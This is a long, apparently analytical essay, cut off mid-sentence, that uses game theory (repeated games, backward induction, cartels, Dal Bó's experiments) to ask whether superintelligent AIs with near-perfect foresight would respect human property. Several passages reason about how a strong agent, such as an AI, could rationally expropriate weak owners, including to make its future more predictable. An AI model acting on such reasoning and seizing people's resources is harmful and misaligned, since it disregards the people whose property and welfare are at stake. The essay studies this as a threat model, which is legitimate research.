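# Would Property Rights Survive Among Agents Who Can Foresee Every Shock?

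## Why the strong leave the property of the weak alone

The state normally protects property through police and courts. Political philosophers and game theorists have long asked what protects it when there is no authority over the parties. Suppose two agents want the same field, and one of them, the strong agent, would win a fight over it. The strong agent could expropriate the weak agent, that is, take all or part of the field without consent or payment, but often it does not.

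The usual explanations appeal to self-interest. The strong agent will meet the weak one again, or others are watching, or it may be weak itself one day. Each explanation seems to depend on some ignorance of the future, so it is unclear how much of them would hold among agents who coordinate very well and foresee nearly every shock (a change in wealth, technology or power that the agents do not choose). People now debate this question about superintelligent AIs and human owners. The economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2009 that he expected vastly more capable robots to respect human property if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours.

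Foreign investment provides a well-documented human case. A company that builds a factory abroad cannot carry it home, and the host government controls the local police and army. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, point out that if governments lost nothing by seizing foreign property, they would always seize it, and nobody would ever invest abroad. Yet people do invest abroad, and in Tomz and Wright's data for 1929 to 2004, expropriations come in waves, with a massive surge in the 1970s and long periods in which most governments left foreign firms alone.

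Governments seized less foreign property in the 1960s and 1970s than headlines of the time suggested. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 firms that were forced to give up ownership in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. These firms made up 4.4% of the foreign-owned stock in those countries by book value, even though the count includes forced sales and forced renegotiations. Another estimate, for 1956 to 1972, puts uncompensated seizures at nearly 20% of all assets, but Cuba accounts for most of that. There were no major expropriations from 1978 to the late 1980s. A theory of restraint therefore has to explain both why governments usually leave foreign property alone and why they sometimes seize it.

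### Property without police

For this purpose, an agent has property in a thing, whether or not it holds legal title, when the others who could take it regularly leave it alone because each of them gains more by doing so than by taking it. Such a pattern is self-enforcing, because each party's own interest sustains it without an outside enforcer. Thomas and Worrall apply the same test to contracts between investors and host states, where the long-term benefits of keeping the contract must exceed whatever either side could gain in the short term by breaking it.

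David Friedman (1994), in *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, argues that police and courts are not enough to explain property, because somebody then has to explain why the men with guns behave as they do. His main example is Hong Kong, which Communist China left in British hands for decades. Moral respect cannot explain this, since Maoists thought they owed none to the British government or to the earlier Chinese governments that had signed the agreements. Law does not explain it well either, because international law is weak and the two countries were at war for part of the period. Friedman also rejects the idea that British rule suited Beijing, because China declined to renew the lease on the New Territories, which ran out in 1997. This last argument is weaker than the others, since an arrangement can suit a government in 1960 and not in 1997, but the example does show China respecting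 Britain's claim with very little support from law or morality.

David Hume described how such a pattern could start. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he compares property to two men rowing a boat, who have promised each other nothing but each pull because the other does. In the same way, I leave another person's goods alone "provided he will act in the same manner with regard to me", and the habit strengthens as people learn from experience the disadvantages of breaking it. This condition assumes that I have goods the other person could take.

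### A game of taking and respecting

A small game between a farmer, the weak agent, and an armed neighbour, the strong one, quantifies the trade-off. Each season the farmer decides how much to plant, and after the harvest the neighbour decides whether to respect the crop or take it. If the farmer plants the whole field and the neighbour respects the crop, they trade, which is worth 4 to the neighbour. Taking the whole crop instead is worth 10. The extra gain from taking it today, 6, is the *temptation*. A farmer who expects theft plants only a corner of the field and hides most of what grows there, so the neighbour finds only 1 to take.

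If the game is played only once, it ends badly for both sides. Nothing comes after the harvest, so the neighbour takes whatever is there. The farmer foresees this and plants the corner, which leaves the neighbour with 1 when it could have had 4. These two plans form an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan.

The game now repeats every season without end. The farmer plants the whole field as long as the neighbour has never stolen, and after a single theft plants only the corner for good. A theft therefore reduces the neighbour's gain from 4 to 1 in every later season, a loss of 3 each time. The importance of those losses today depends on the *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on a gain next period relative to the same gain now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 4 next season counts as 3.6 today, and the same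 gain a season later counts as 3.24. The *continuation value* is the sum of these discounted gains over all later seasons. For a discount factor δ and a constant gain each season, it equals that gain times δ/(1 − δ).

| Discount factor | Respect now and later | Take now, then live off the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| 2/3 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| 0.9 | 4 + 36 = 40 | 10 + 9 = 19 |

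In each sum, the first number is today's gain and the second is the continuation value, which is what future seasons are worth to the neighbour today. The neighbour steals if its discount factor δ, the weight it gives next season relative to this one, is below two-thirds, and otherwise leaves the property alone. More generally, the property is safe when the extra gain from stealing today is no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times what the neighbour would lose in each later season.

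The farmer must also be willing to carry out the threat. The farmer is, because someone who expects theft does best by planting only the corner. A neighbour who faces only a corner's worth of crop can do no better than take it, so the farmer's expectation is correct.

Property does not survive if both sides know which season will be the last. Suppose they know that the game stops after season 50. In season 50 there is no future to protect, so the neighbour will take the crop, and the farmer will plant only the corner whatever has happened before. Good behaviour in season 49 therefore earns nothing in season 50, so the neighbour will take the crop in season 49 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Game theorists call solving a game from its last move to its first *backward induction*. Thomas and Worrall use it to dismiss models of foreign investment with a final period,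 because the host country would certainly expropriate at the end and the investor, knowing this, would never invest. Adding more seasons before a known end does not change the result, so property survives in the table only because the neighbour never reaches a season that is known to be the last.

The farmer cannot hit back, which is a strong assumption. Muthoo (2002), in *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights*, lets both sides work and both sides fight. In each period the two players choose how long to work, and then either of them can start a fight. Each has some probability of winning and carrying off everything the other has produced, and there is some chance that the fight settles nothing. Without secure property both players work less than they otherwise would, since part of the product may go to the other. Muthoo then derives the lowest discount factor at which a player will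 respect the other's output, if any theft ends the arrangement for good:

critical discount factor = 1 − G / (p × E)

G is what the player gains per period from living with secure property, p is the player's chance of winning a fight, and E is the extra output that the other player produces when secure. For the armed neighbour, G is 3, p is 1 and E is 9 (a crop of 10 to take instead of 1), so the formula again gives two-thirds.

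However, G need not be positive. A player who fights well and produces little may do better under theft than under property rights. The critical discount factor is then greater than 1, and no amount of patience will make that player respect others' property under this arrangement.

### How weak is too weak?

Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody is strong enough to be safe. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he writes that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in prudence, because it comes from experience, which everyone gets in about the same amount.

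Hobbes thinks this equality leads people to take each other's goods. Because everyone has some hope of winning, two people who want the same thing become enemies, and whoever plants or builds can expect others to join forces and take the product. The safest course is to strike first. Without a common power to keep everyone in awe, there is no "mine" and "thine", and each person has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. But equality also gives the strong as much reason as the weak to fear death, which Hobbes lists first among the passions that incline people to peace. The strong, too, stand to gain from an order that ends the fighting.

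Hume considers what remains without that fear in *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argues there that rules of property exist because they are useful and lapse where they are not. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would bother to divide it. After a shipwreck, people grab what will save them, whoever owned it before. Perfectly generous people would need no fences, and an honest man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself with whatever sword is nearest. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, so people have rules of property.

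Hume imagines creatures living among us who are rational but so weak in body and mind that they can never resist us, or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thinks that humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind us at all. They could own nothing, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that these creatures can still obey, hand things over and resent their position. But they are neither parties to the conventions that create rights nor beneficiaries of them.

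In the farming game, Hume's case sets the later loss at zero, so nothing offsets the temptation of 6 at any discount factor. Muthoo's model gives a similar result, since a player generally loses by making property secure when the other's chance of winning a fight is close to zero. But if the strong player is almost certain to win every fight, the weak one has hardly any reason to work, and there is hardly anything to steal. Hume rules out the possibility that an agent who cannot fight will stop working by assuming "servile obedience" as well as weakness.

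Hume believed that the case was real. He wrote that it describes our position towards animals, and that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards Native Americans, and so had thrown off all restraints of justice. But according to the law-and-economics blog TOTM's summary of Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney's 1994 article, *Raid or Trade?*, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which warfare became the usual way to settle disputes. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government also used its military superiority to push down the prices it paid for land. So power affected the terms of purchase as well as the choice between buying and taking. A sale at a price that one side's army has lowered is hard to classify as either respect for property or expropriation, and Hume's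 sharp line between those who can own and those who cannot seems in practice to be a matter of degree.

Hume's third example is the subjection of women in many nations. He says men have the force to maintain this tyranny when they are united, but women are commonly able to break up the alliance, so the men's power depends on their staying united.

Ivana Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and names the condition at stake "the rough equality of power". In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), James Buchanan warns that a theory which starts from natural equality is easy to refute with facts, and sets out to derive property from self-interest without that assumption. Muthoo's results give Buchanan some support, since players of unequal strength can sustain property in the model. In the extreme case,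 they support him only if the weak side has something to offer.

Hume's case is hard because self-interest gives an agent reason to leave property alone only if taking it would harm the agent in some way, and Hume describes owners whose loss does the taker no harm. Few real owners are in quite that position, perhaps partly because the strong cannot be sure that taking is safe. Hume writes that no inconvenience "ever" results from a power so firmly established in nature, but a strong agent who merely expects to stay strong does not know that. An agent with excellent foresight might know it, and could then take freely from people whom a less certain agent would have left alone. It might equally foresee that it will need those people in ten years, which would give it a reason to respect their property now.

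Sympathy and moral conviction could still protect the weak. Compassion is the only protection Hume leaves the creatures, although in the *Treatise* he thought benevolence towards strangers too weak to restrain the love of gain. Either motive may be enough to restrain a particular agent. But both depend on what the strong agent cares about, and the puzzle is whether property would last if that agent cared only about its own gain.

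A strong agent could still have four reasons to leave the property of the weak alone. It may expect to deal with the same owner again, and taking the property would end those dealings. It may live partly off what the weak produce, so seizing everything now would leave it little for later. Others may judge from its conduct whether to trust it. Hobbes gave a similar answer to the "Foole", who sees no reason to keep agreements when breaking them benefits him. Finally, it may not know whether it will still be the strong one the next time someone decides whose property is safe.

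## What complete foresight would include and what it could not

These four reasons may all depend on ignorance, but not always of the same thing. A neighbour may not know which harvest will be the last, which is a fact about nature, or whether the farmer will plant next year, which is another agent's choice. Strictly, foreseeing every shock removes only the first kind of ignorance, so an agent with such foresight would not necessarily know what others will choose.

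Suppose a river will permanently flood the farmer's field after the harvest of season 50. Knowing that the flood is coming is knowledge of nature, whereas knowing whether the farmer will keep planting until then, or whether the neighbour will steal, is knowledge of other agents' choices.

An agent may also know its own future choices. It cannot use this knowledge to decide what to do today, because if it already knew, there would be nothing left to decide. But it can work out what will be in its interest later. The neighbour can see that it will take the crop in season 50. It would gladly promise not to, since the farmer would then plant the whole field that season, but foreseeing the theft gives the neighbour no way to make the promise binding.

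Finally, agents may or may not know what the others know. Game theorists call a fact *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### Private and shared foresight

The flood's effects depend heavily on who knows about it. One example is the most patient neighbour in the earlier table, who has a discount factor of 0.9.

If only the farmer knows about the flood, all fifty harvests are safe, because in season 50 the neighbour still expects future gains from leaving the crop alone. If only the neighbour knows, it respects the crop for 49 seasons and takes the fiftieth. It has no reason to steal earlier, because taking the crop in season 49 is worth 10.9 (10 now plus 0.9 for next season's corner), while waiting is worth 13 (4 now plus 9 for next season's full crop). If the flood is common knowledge, the farmer plants only the corner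 from the first season, by the backward induction described earlier.

The neighbour does better when it alone foresees the flood than when everyone does. So does the farmer, if it values 49 seasons of trade more than the one crop it loses. Shared foresight can also destroy mutual insurance, since nobody will insure a barn that everyone knows is about to burn.

Many cases lie between private and common knowledge. Suppose both know about the flood, but each thinks the other does not. The neighbour still waits until season 50, and the farmer still plants the whole field. If the farmer finds out that the neighbour knows, it will plant only the corner in season 50. If the neighbour then finds out about this plan, it has nothing to wait for, so it takes the crop in season 49. Each further round of discovery ends property one season earlier, and it takes about fifty rounds to reach the first season.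 Two agents could therefore both foresee the flood perfectly and still maintain property almost until the end, if they underestimate how much the other has worked out.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Predictions do not affect whether the river floods, but agents may change their plans when they learn what others expect of them.

This need not make prediction impossible. In the farming game, the farmer will be right if it expects theft, and also if it expects a patient enough neighbour to respect its property. Both patterns are consistent with the same weather, soil and discount factor, so an agent that knew every shock would still not know which pattern would occur.

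When two sides have directly opposed interests, there may be no prediction that both can share and that comes true. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, used an episode from Arthur Conan Doyle to illustrate this in a 1935 article on perfect foresight and economic equilibrium. Sherlock Holmes leaves London on the train to Dover, from where he can escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, can follow on a faster special train. Holmes expects Moriarty to go straight to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and watches the special train go past.

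Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had foreseen that Holmes would get off at Canterbury. Moriarty would have stopped there too. But if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on to Dover, so Moriarty should have gone to Dover after all, and so on for ever. The two men cannot both be perfect predictors. If they end up at the same station, Holmes predicted wrongly, since he would have avoided Moriarty if he could. If they end up at different stations, Moriarty predicted wrongly. Morgenstern concluded that economists could not consistently assume that everyone has perfect foresight.

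The argument is consistent with one of them being a perfect predictor. Moriarty could foresee Holmes's every move if Holmes could not foresee his. This matters when the strong agent is also much smarter than the owners it deals with, because it might predict them very well while they can hardly predict it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern returned to the story in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and solved it with *mixed strategies*, which are plans to choose at random with fixed odds. They gave Moriarty 100 for catching Holmes and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes to Dover, they scored it as 0, because the chase continues. In the solution, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4, so Holmes dies with probability 0.48. Moriarty can expect 40 from Dover (0.4 × 100) and also 40 from Canterbury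 (0.4 × −50 + 0.6 × 100), so he cannot gain by changing his odds, and neither can Holmes.

With mixed strategies, each man can correctly know the other's strategy without knowing which station the other will go to. This preserves the idea that two opponents can understand each other completely, but gives up the idea that each knows what the other will do.

Mixed strategies also require each side to have some source of randomness that the other cannot foresee. If Holmes tosses a coin to choose his station, the way it lands is itself a chance event, so a Moriarty who foresaw every shock of nature would know the result and be waiting at the right station. If Holmes could foresee Moriarty's coin as well, the original paradox would return.

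The same problem comes up with property that an owner can hide. Suppose the farmer can store the grain in either of two barns, and the neighbour has time to search only one. If the farmer picks a barn at random, the neighbour finds the grain half the time, or every time if it can predict the farmer's choice. Foresight about choices therefore hurts the weak agent directly, even if the neighbour's patience and what it has to lose stay the same.

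### Learning to predict an opponent

Holmes and Moriarty can work out each other's odds because each knows exactly what the other wants. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that without this knowledge, in some games they could not learn the odds by watching each other, even if they played for ever.

Foster and Young start from matching pennies, a game in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. When the prize is a dollar, each can work out that the other will play heads half the time. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with treats that depend on how the coins land. A can win an ice cream cone or a milkshake, and B can win a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these. The players meet once a day and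 their tastes never change, so it seems they should eventually learn.

The first case is two players who care only about the current day. If A is sure enough of B's next move to play tails for certain, then a B who predicts well will expect tails and play heads, and A's prediction fails. For both to predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random. But a rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to it. If after ten days B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, B will choose at random only if its liking for coke, its dislike of buying cones and so on balance exactly at that probability. B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, while only finitely many predictions are possible after ten days of play, so the probability of an exact balance is zero. Therefore, on any given day, at least one of the two is predicting badly.

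The full theorem also covers players who look ahead, and its conditions are as follows:

- There are two players with finitely many actions, and the game is zero-sum (what one gains, the other loses), or very nearly so.
- In every equilibrium of the underlying game, both players choose at random among all their actions.
- Before play begins, chance changes each payoff by a small amount drawn from a continuous range, and each player sees only its own payoffs.
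- The players are perfectly rational, have discount factors below 1, and learn about each other only from the actions they observe.

If the changes to the payoffs are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, even approximately. That player may sometimes predict well, but its average error does not shrink to zero, so bad predictions do not become rare. This holds whatever the players believe at the start and whatever rule they use to learn. An outsider might still find regularities in how often each side plays heads, but the players cannot use these to predict the next move reliably.

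An earlier result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer seems to contradict this. They showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies their opponents actually use. Foster and Young cite John Nachbar's reply that this condition is very hard to meet in games like matching pennies, because players who best respond to their beliefs end up using strategies that those beliefs had ruled out.

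The theorem applies more to the farmer's two barns than to the farming game. In the farming game, trade makes both the farmer and the neighbour better off, and each pattern they might settle into involves definite actions that the other can predict. The theorem also requires payoffs to stay private, so it does not cover agents who can inspect each other's minds. It does show that even a very good observer cannot always make up for not knowing what an opponent wants.

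### Would omniscient agents need property?

Friedrich Hayek writes in *The Constitution of Liberty* that if people were omniscient, and knew even their own future desires, "there would be little case for liberty" (excerpted in FEE's *The Case for Freedom*, 1960). He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work or who will have them, so a society does better by letting many people try things independently than by following the plan of its wisest member. Hayek calls all institutions of freedom adaptations to this ignorance. Private property seems to be one of them, since it lets people try things with their own land and tools without first convincing anyone else.

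The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib (2017), thinks Hayek badly overstates the point. He argues that even if everyone knew exactly what everyone else wanted, people without freedom would still be subject to government force, and there is no reason to expect a government to give us what we want just because it knows what that is.

This objection seems right to me about property. Hayek explains why secure property is useful to a society, and omniscience could well remove that use. But property also has to restrain people who would gain by taking from others, and their temptation does not come from ignorance.

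In the farming game, an impatient neighbour knows exactly how large the crop is and steals it anyway. Better information can even make theft easier, for example when the farmer is hiding grain.

Hayek also says that individual liberty would make complete foresight impossible, and he imagines a civilisation that predicts almost perfectly by permitting only actions whose results it already knows. A strong agent could restrict the people around it in the same way. If their free use of land and machines is the main thing it cannot predict, taking the land and machines would make its future more predictable. The desire for foresight would then be a motive for expropriation, apart from the value of the property.

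### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems could forecast ordinary public events about as well as the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

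A second benchmark, ForecastBench, provides weaker evidence for a similar conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

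An agent that matched the best human forecasters would still be very far from foreseeing every shock. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, during 2026. He cites this as one example of how they have underestimated AI progress every year. This gap matters for the security of property because AI progress is the sort of shock that can change who is strong.

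Alexander also reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. An agent deciding whether to take someone's property needs conditional forecasts, because it has to compare what others will do if it takes the property with what they will do if it doesn't.

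The agents in the rest of the argument have far more foresight than any of these systems. They know every shock in advance, including every flood, invention and change in power, and this is common knowledge among them. They do not know each other's choices in advance, or the result of any private coin toss an agent uses to choose. They can still reason about what another agent will do from what it stands to gain, as the farmer does when it expects the neighbour to take the last harvest.

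## Repeated dealings when the future is known

The neighbour in the farming game leaves the crop alone because it wants to trade again next season. The *folk theorem* is a general result about such arrangements. It applies when the same players meet repeatedly with no known end, see what the others did, and care enough about the future. Any pattern of average gains that the game can produce can then be an equilibrium, as long as every player gets more than the lowest average the others could force on it. In the best-known version, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986, the threats are credible, meaning that a player who has to punish a thief would choose to do it.

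The farmer can hold the neighbour to 1 a season by planting only the corner. Respect gives the neighbour 4, so the theorem covers it, along with many other patterns. For example, the neighbour could take most of the crop every year and leave the farmer slightly more than it could have hidden in the corner. Permanent theft is also an equilibrium, however patient both sides are. So the theorem shows that repeated dealings can protect property, but not that they will. Fudenberg and Maskin later complained that the theory "does not make sharp predictions", a remark that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette quote in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

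The standard theorem also assumes that the players face the same game every time. In practice harvests, prices and technologies change, so the strong agent's reasons for restraint change too.

### A condition for every date

Suppose that taking the property ends all dealings with the owner, and that the strong agent gets nothing more from the owner afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, it has reason to respect the property for good only if, at every date,

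temptation today ≤ δ × (dealings next period) + δ² × (dealings the period after) + …

The right-hand side is the continuation value. An agent with foresight can calculate it from what will actually happen, while an agent that cannot foresee shocks has to use averages.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and each period's dealings are worth either 2 or 0 to the strong agent, with equal probability. The average is 1, so without foresight the continuation value is 1 × 0.9/0.1 = 9 at every date. A strong agent facing a temptation of 5 therefore leaves the property alone.

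Now suppose the agent can foresee the next ten periods, but nothing after them. If all ten will be worthless, the 9 is delayed by ten periods and is worth only 9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.1, so the agent takes the property. If all ten will be good, they add about 11.7, and the continuation value rises to about 14.9.

| What the strong agent foresees | Continuation value | Temptation of 5 | Temptation of 12 |
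|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | Respects | Takes now |
| Ten worthless periods | 3.1 | Takes now | Takes now |
| Ten good periods | 14.9 | Respects | Waits |

Foresight spreads out the continuation values but leaves their average over all possible futures at 9. An agent that foresaw the entire sequence would face values anywhere between 0 and 18, and at about one date in forty the value would be below 5. Foresight therefore breaks some arrangements that would have held without it.

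Foresight also delays some seizures, as the last column shows. With a temptation of 12, an agent without foresight takes the property at once. An agent that foresees ten good periods waits, because waiting one good period and then taking the property is worth 0.9 × (2 + 12) = 12.6 today, compared with 12 for taking it now. It collects the gains from all ten good periods and takes the property in the tenth, when the next period is worth only 1 on average and waiting would bring 0.9 × (1 + 12) = 11.7.

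The owner in this case keeps the property for ten more periods and then loses it. Even this delay occurs only if the owner keeps dealing until the end, because it either does not know what is coming or has no better option.

### Cartels in booms and slumps

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, groups of rival firms that keep their prices high together. No court will enforce a cartel agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing. Unlike the farmer, every member of a cartel can cheat, by slightly undercutting the others. The cheater can take the whole market for a while, and then a price war destroys everyone's profits.

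Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, study cartels facing random changes in demand. Firms know current demand when they set their prices, but they can't use it to predict future demand. The profits they expect from future cooperation are therefore always the same, while the temptation to cheat is greatest when demand is high. The cartel responds by lowering its prices in booms, which reduces what a firm can gain by cheating.

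A small example shows how lowering the price in a boom can keep firms from undercutting each other. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.6 share a market that, at the monopoly price, yields a total profit of 10 in a boom and 2 in a slump, with equal chance. In a boom, each firm earns 5 at that price but could earn almost 10 by undercutting, a gain of almost 5. Each firm's share averages 3 per period, so the future profit it would lose by cheating is worth 3 × 0.6/0.4 = 4.5, and cheating pays. If the firms lower the boom price until the market yields only 6, the gain from undercutting falls to almost 3. The average share falls to 2 and the value of future profit to 3, which is just enough to deter cheating.

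Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let demand follow a cycle that firms can anticipate. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but collusion is hardest in recessions, when demand is falling, because a price war would then cost the firms relatively little future profit. At the same level of demand, the cartel's price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

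With foresight, the most dangerous moment therefore comes during the decline rather than at the peak. If the same holds for property, an owner is in most danger when the strong agent foresees that dealings with that owner will soon be worth less, even if the property has not gained value.

A cartel may gain from knowing less. Suppose the two firms cannot tell a boom from a slump when they set their prices, and a boom brings more customers but does not change what each will pay. The market then yields 6 on average at the monopoly price. The temptation of 3 is less than the continuation value of 4.5, so the firms can charge the monopoly price in every period. Together they earn 6 on average, compared with 4 when they can see demand.

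Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, work out how much an intermediary should tell a cartel about demand. They had in mind companies like RealPage, which recommends rents to competing landlords and which the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024. In their main model, the intermediary does best for the cartel by reporting the exact level of demand when it is below some cutoff and reporting only that demand is high when it is above the cutoff.

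By contrast, *Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) had found that better demand forecasts can lower prices because they make cheating more tempting in predicted booms. Sugaya and Wolitzky attribute the difference to the earlier paper's assumption that firms receive all of the algorithm's information. The two results are compatible, and both imply that firms can find it harder to resist cheating when they all know more.

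*Public information in Markov games* (Kloosterman, 2015) proves a more general result for games that change from period to period according to fixed probabilities. If payoffs satisfy a curvature condition, better public information about future games never expands the set of payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium, and may shrink it. The basic result covers only equilibria in which all players behave alike, which hardly fits a strong agent and a weak one, but a stricter curvature condition extends it to unequal behaviour. Intuitively, informed players need a reason for restraint after every piece of news, rather than only on average.

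Agents with complete foresight cannot use Sugaya and Wolitzky's remedy, because an intermediary cannot hide a boom from agents who already know it is coming.

### When both sides see the end coming

In the farming game, property disappears from the first season if both sides know which season will be the last. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies gossip among language models, proves that cooperation collapses in the same way when players decide whether to give up something to help someone else. The argument works only if, at each step, today's choice does not affect tomorrow's gains.

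That is not always so when only one side can gain by breaking the arrangement. Suppose a blacksmith repairs the neighbour's tools for cash, and each repair benefits both of them on the spot. The neighbour could seize the forge and sell it for 12, but there would be no more repairs, which are worth 2 a day to the neighbour. Both know that the neighbour will move away after day 50. The blacksmith still has every reason to do the last repair, since it pays for itself that same day. So by leaving the forge alone on day 49, the neighbour gets another repair on day 50. At a discount factor of 0.9 it waits until the last day and then takes the forge. (If the forge were worth more than 18, it would take it on the first day, and would do so even if the repairs could go on for ever.)

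A known end therefore sets the date of the theft without making dealings collapse from the start. The farmer risks a new crop every season and will plant less when it expects theft, whereas the blacksmith's forge is already in place. If the blacksmith could move the forge, it would leave the night before the theft. The neighbour would then have to steal a day earlier, the blacksmith would leave earlier still, and dealings would unravel.

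An owner may not be able to prevent this by fighting back against every thief. *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), by the economist Reinhard Selten, describes the difficulty. A chain has shops in twenty towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 in a town if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war and earn nothing. A price war is worthwhile only if it deters later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the chain will share. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot deter the twentieth rival, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. All twenty rivals enter, and the chain earns 40 instead of a possible 100.

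Selten accepted the logic but said he would still fight the early rivals if he were in the chain's position. An owner facing a known series of thieves has the same problem, unless the thieves are unsure what sort of owner it is.

Dealings that never end avoid this argument, but complete foresight can bring it back. In the example with a temptation of 5 and dealings worth 2 or 0, both sides now foresee the whole endless sequence, and the owner hides its property whenever it expects theft. Somewhere ahead are thirteen worthless periods in a row. Just before this run, the continuation value would be only about 4.6 even if every later period were good, so the strong agent would take the property. The owner will therefore hide it first. One period earlier, the strong agent has even less to look forward to, because the next useful dealings lie beyond the run. It would take the property in that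 period too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to today.

In an endless series of fair coin tosses, runs of thirteen tails are certain to keep occurring. The first takes 16,382 tosses on average, but the argument holds however long it takes. With complete and shared foresight, the strong agent therefore never respects this owner's property, although without foresight the temptation of 5 is always well below the continuation value of 9.

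This result assumes that the temptation to cheat never shrinks. A cartel in Rotemberg and Saloner's model reduces its profits when cheating is most tempting, and an owner who could expose less of its property before a bad stretch might preserve the arrangement in the same way. The result also depends on shocks that can produce long bad runs. A run of thirteen bad years could not occur in a seasonal trade that is poor every winter and good every summer.

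### Students with dice and students with deadlines

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested how much it matters that people know when their dealings will end. He had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play the *prisoner's dilemma*, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, two cooperators got 65 points each and two defectors got 35 each. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the other player got 10.

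In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game continued. The students knew the probability of continuing, which was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the expected length was 1, 2 or 4 rounds. In the other half, the students knew that the game would last exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds. The two kinds of game had the same expected lengths but differed in whether players knew in advance which round would be the last. The students earned cash in proportion to their points and never played two games against the same person.

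After the first three games of each treatment, in which they were still learning, the students cooperated 38% of the time in dice games that averaged four rounds and 21% of the time in games of exactly four rounds. The rates already differed in the first round, at 46% and 35%. By the fourth round they were 35% and 11%, the latter about the same as when the students played only once.

Dal Bó also changed the points slightly to test whether the students responded to the condition for cooperation. With a 1/2 chance of another round, the discount factor is in effect 1/2, so the continuation value equals one round's gains. In the version above, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 35 points immediately and loses an expected 30 later, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the other version, each player earned 75 points from mutual cooperation and 45 from mutual defection. The immediate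 gain from defecting falls to 25 while the expected later loss stays at 30, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second.

These results support the theory quite well, but not strict backward induction, which predicts no cooperation in a game of exactly four rounds. The students seem to have learned part of the argument as they played. In the four-round games, cooperation fell from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth. Dal Bó and Fréchette later had people play between 23 and 77 games with random endings. Cooperation declined to low levels with experience where it could not be an equilibrium.

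*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a different definition of equilibrium, under which cooperation can survive a known end. Each player picks a single probability of following the rule "cooperate until someone defects", and has to use that probability in every round. It therefore cannot plan to defect only at the end. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium if and only if

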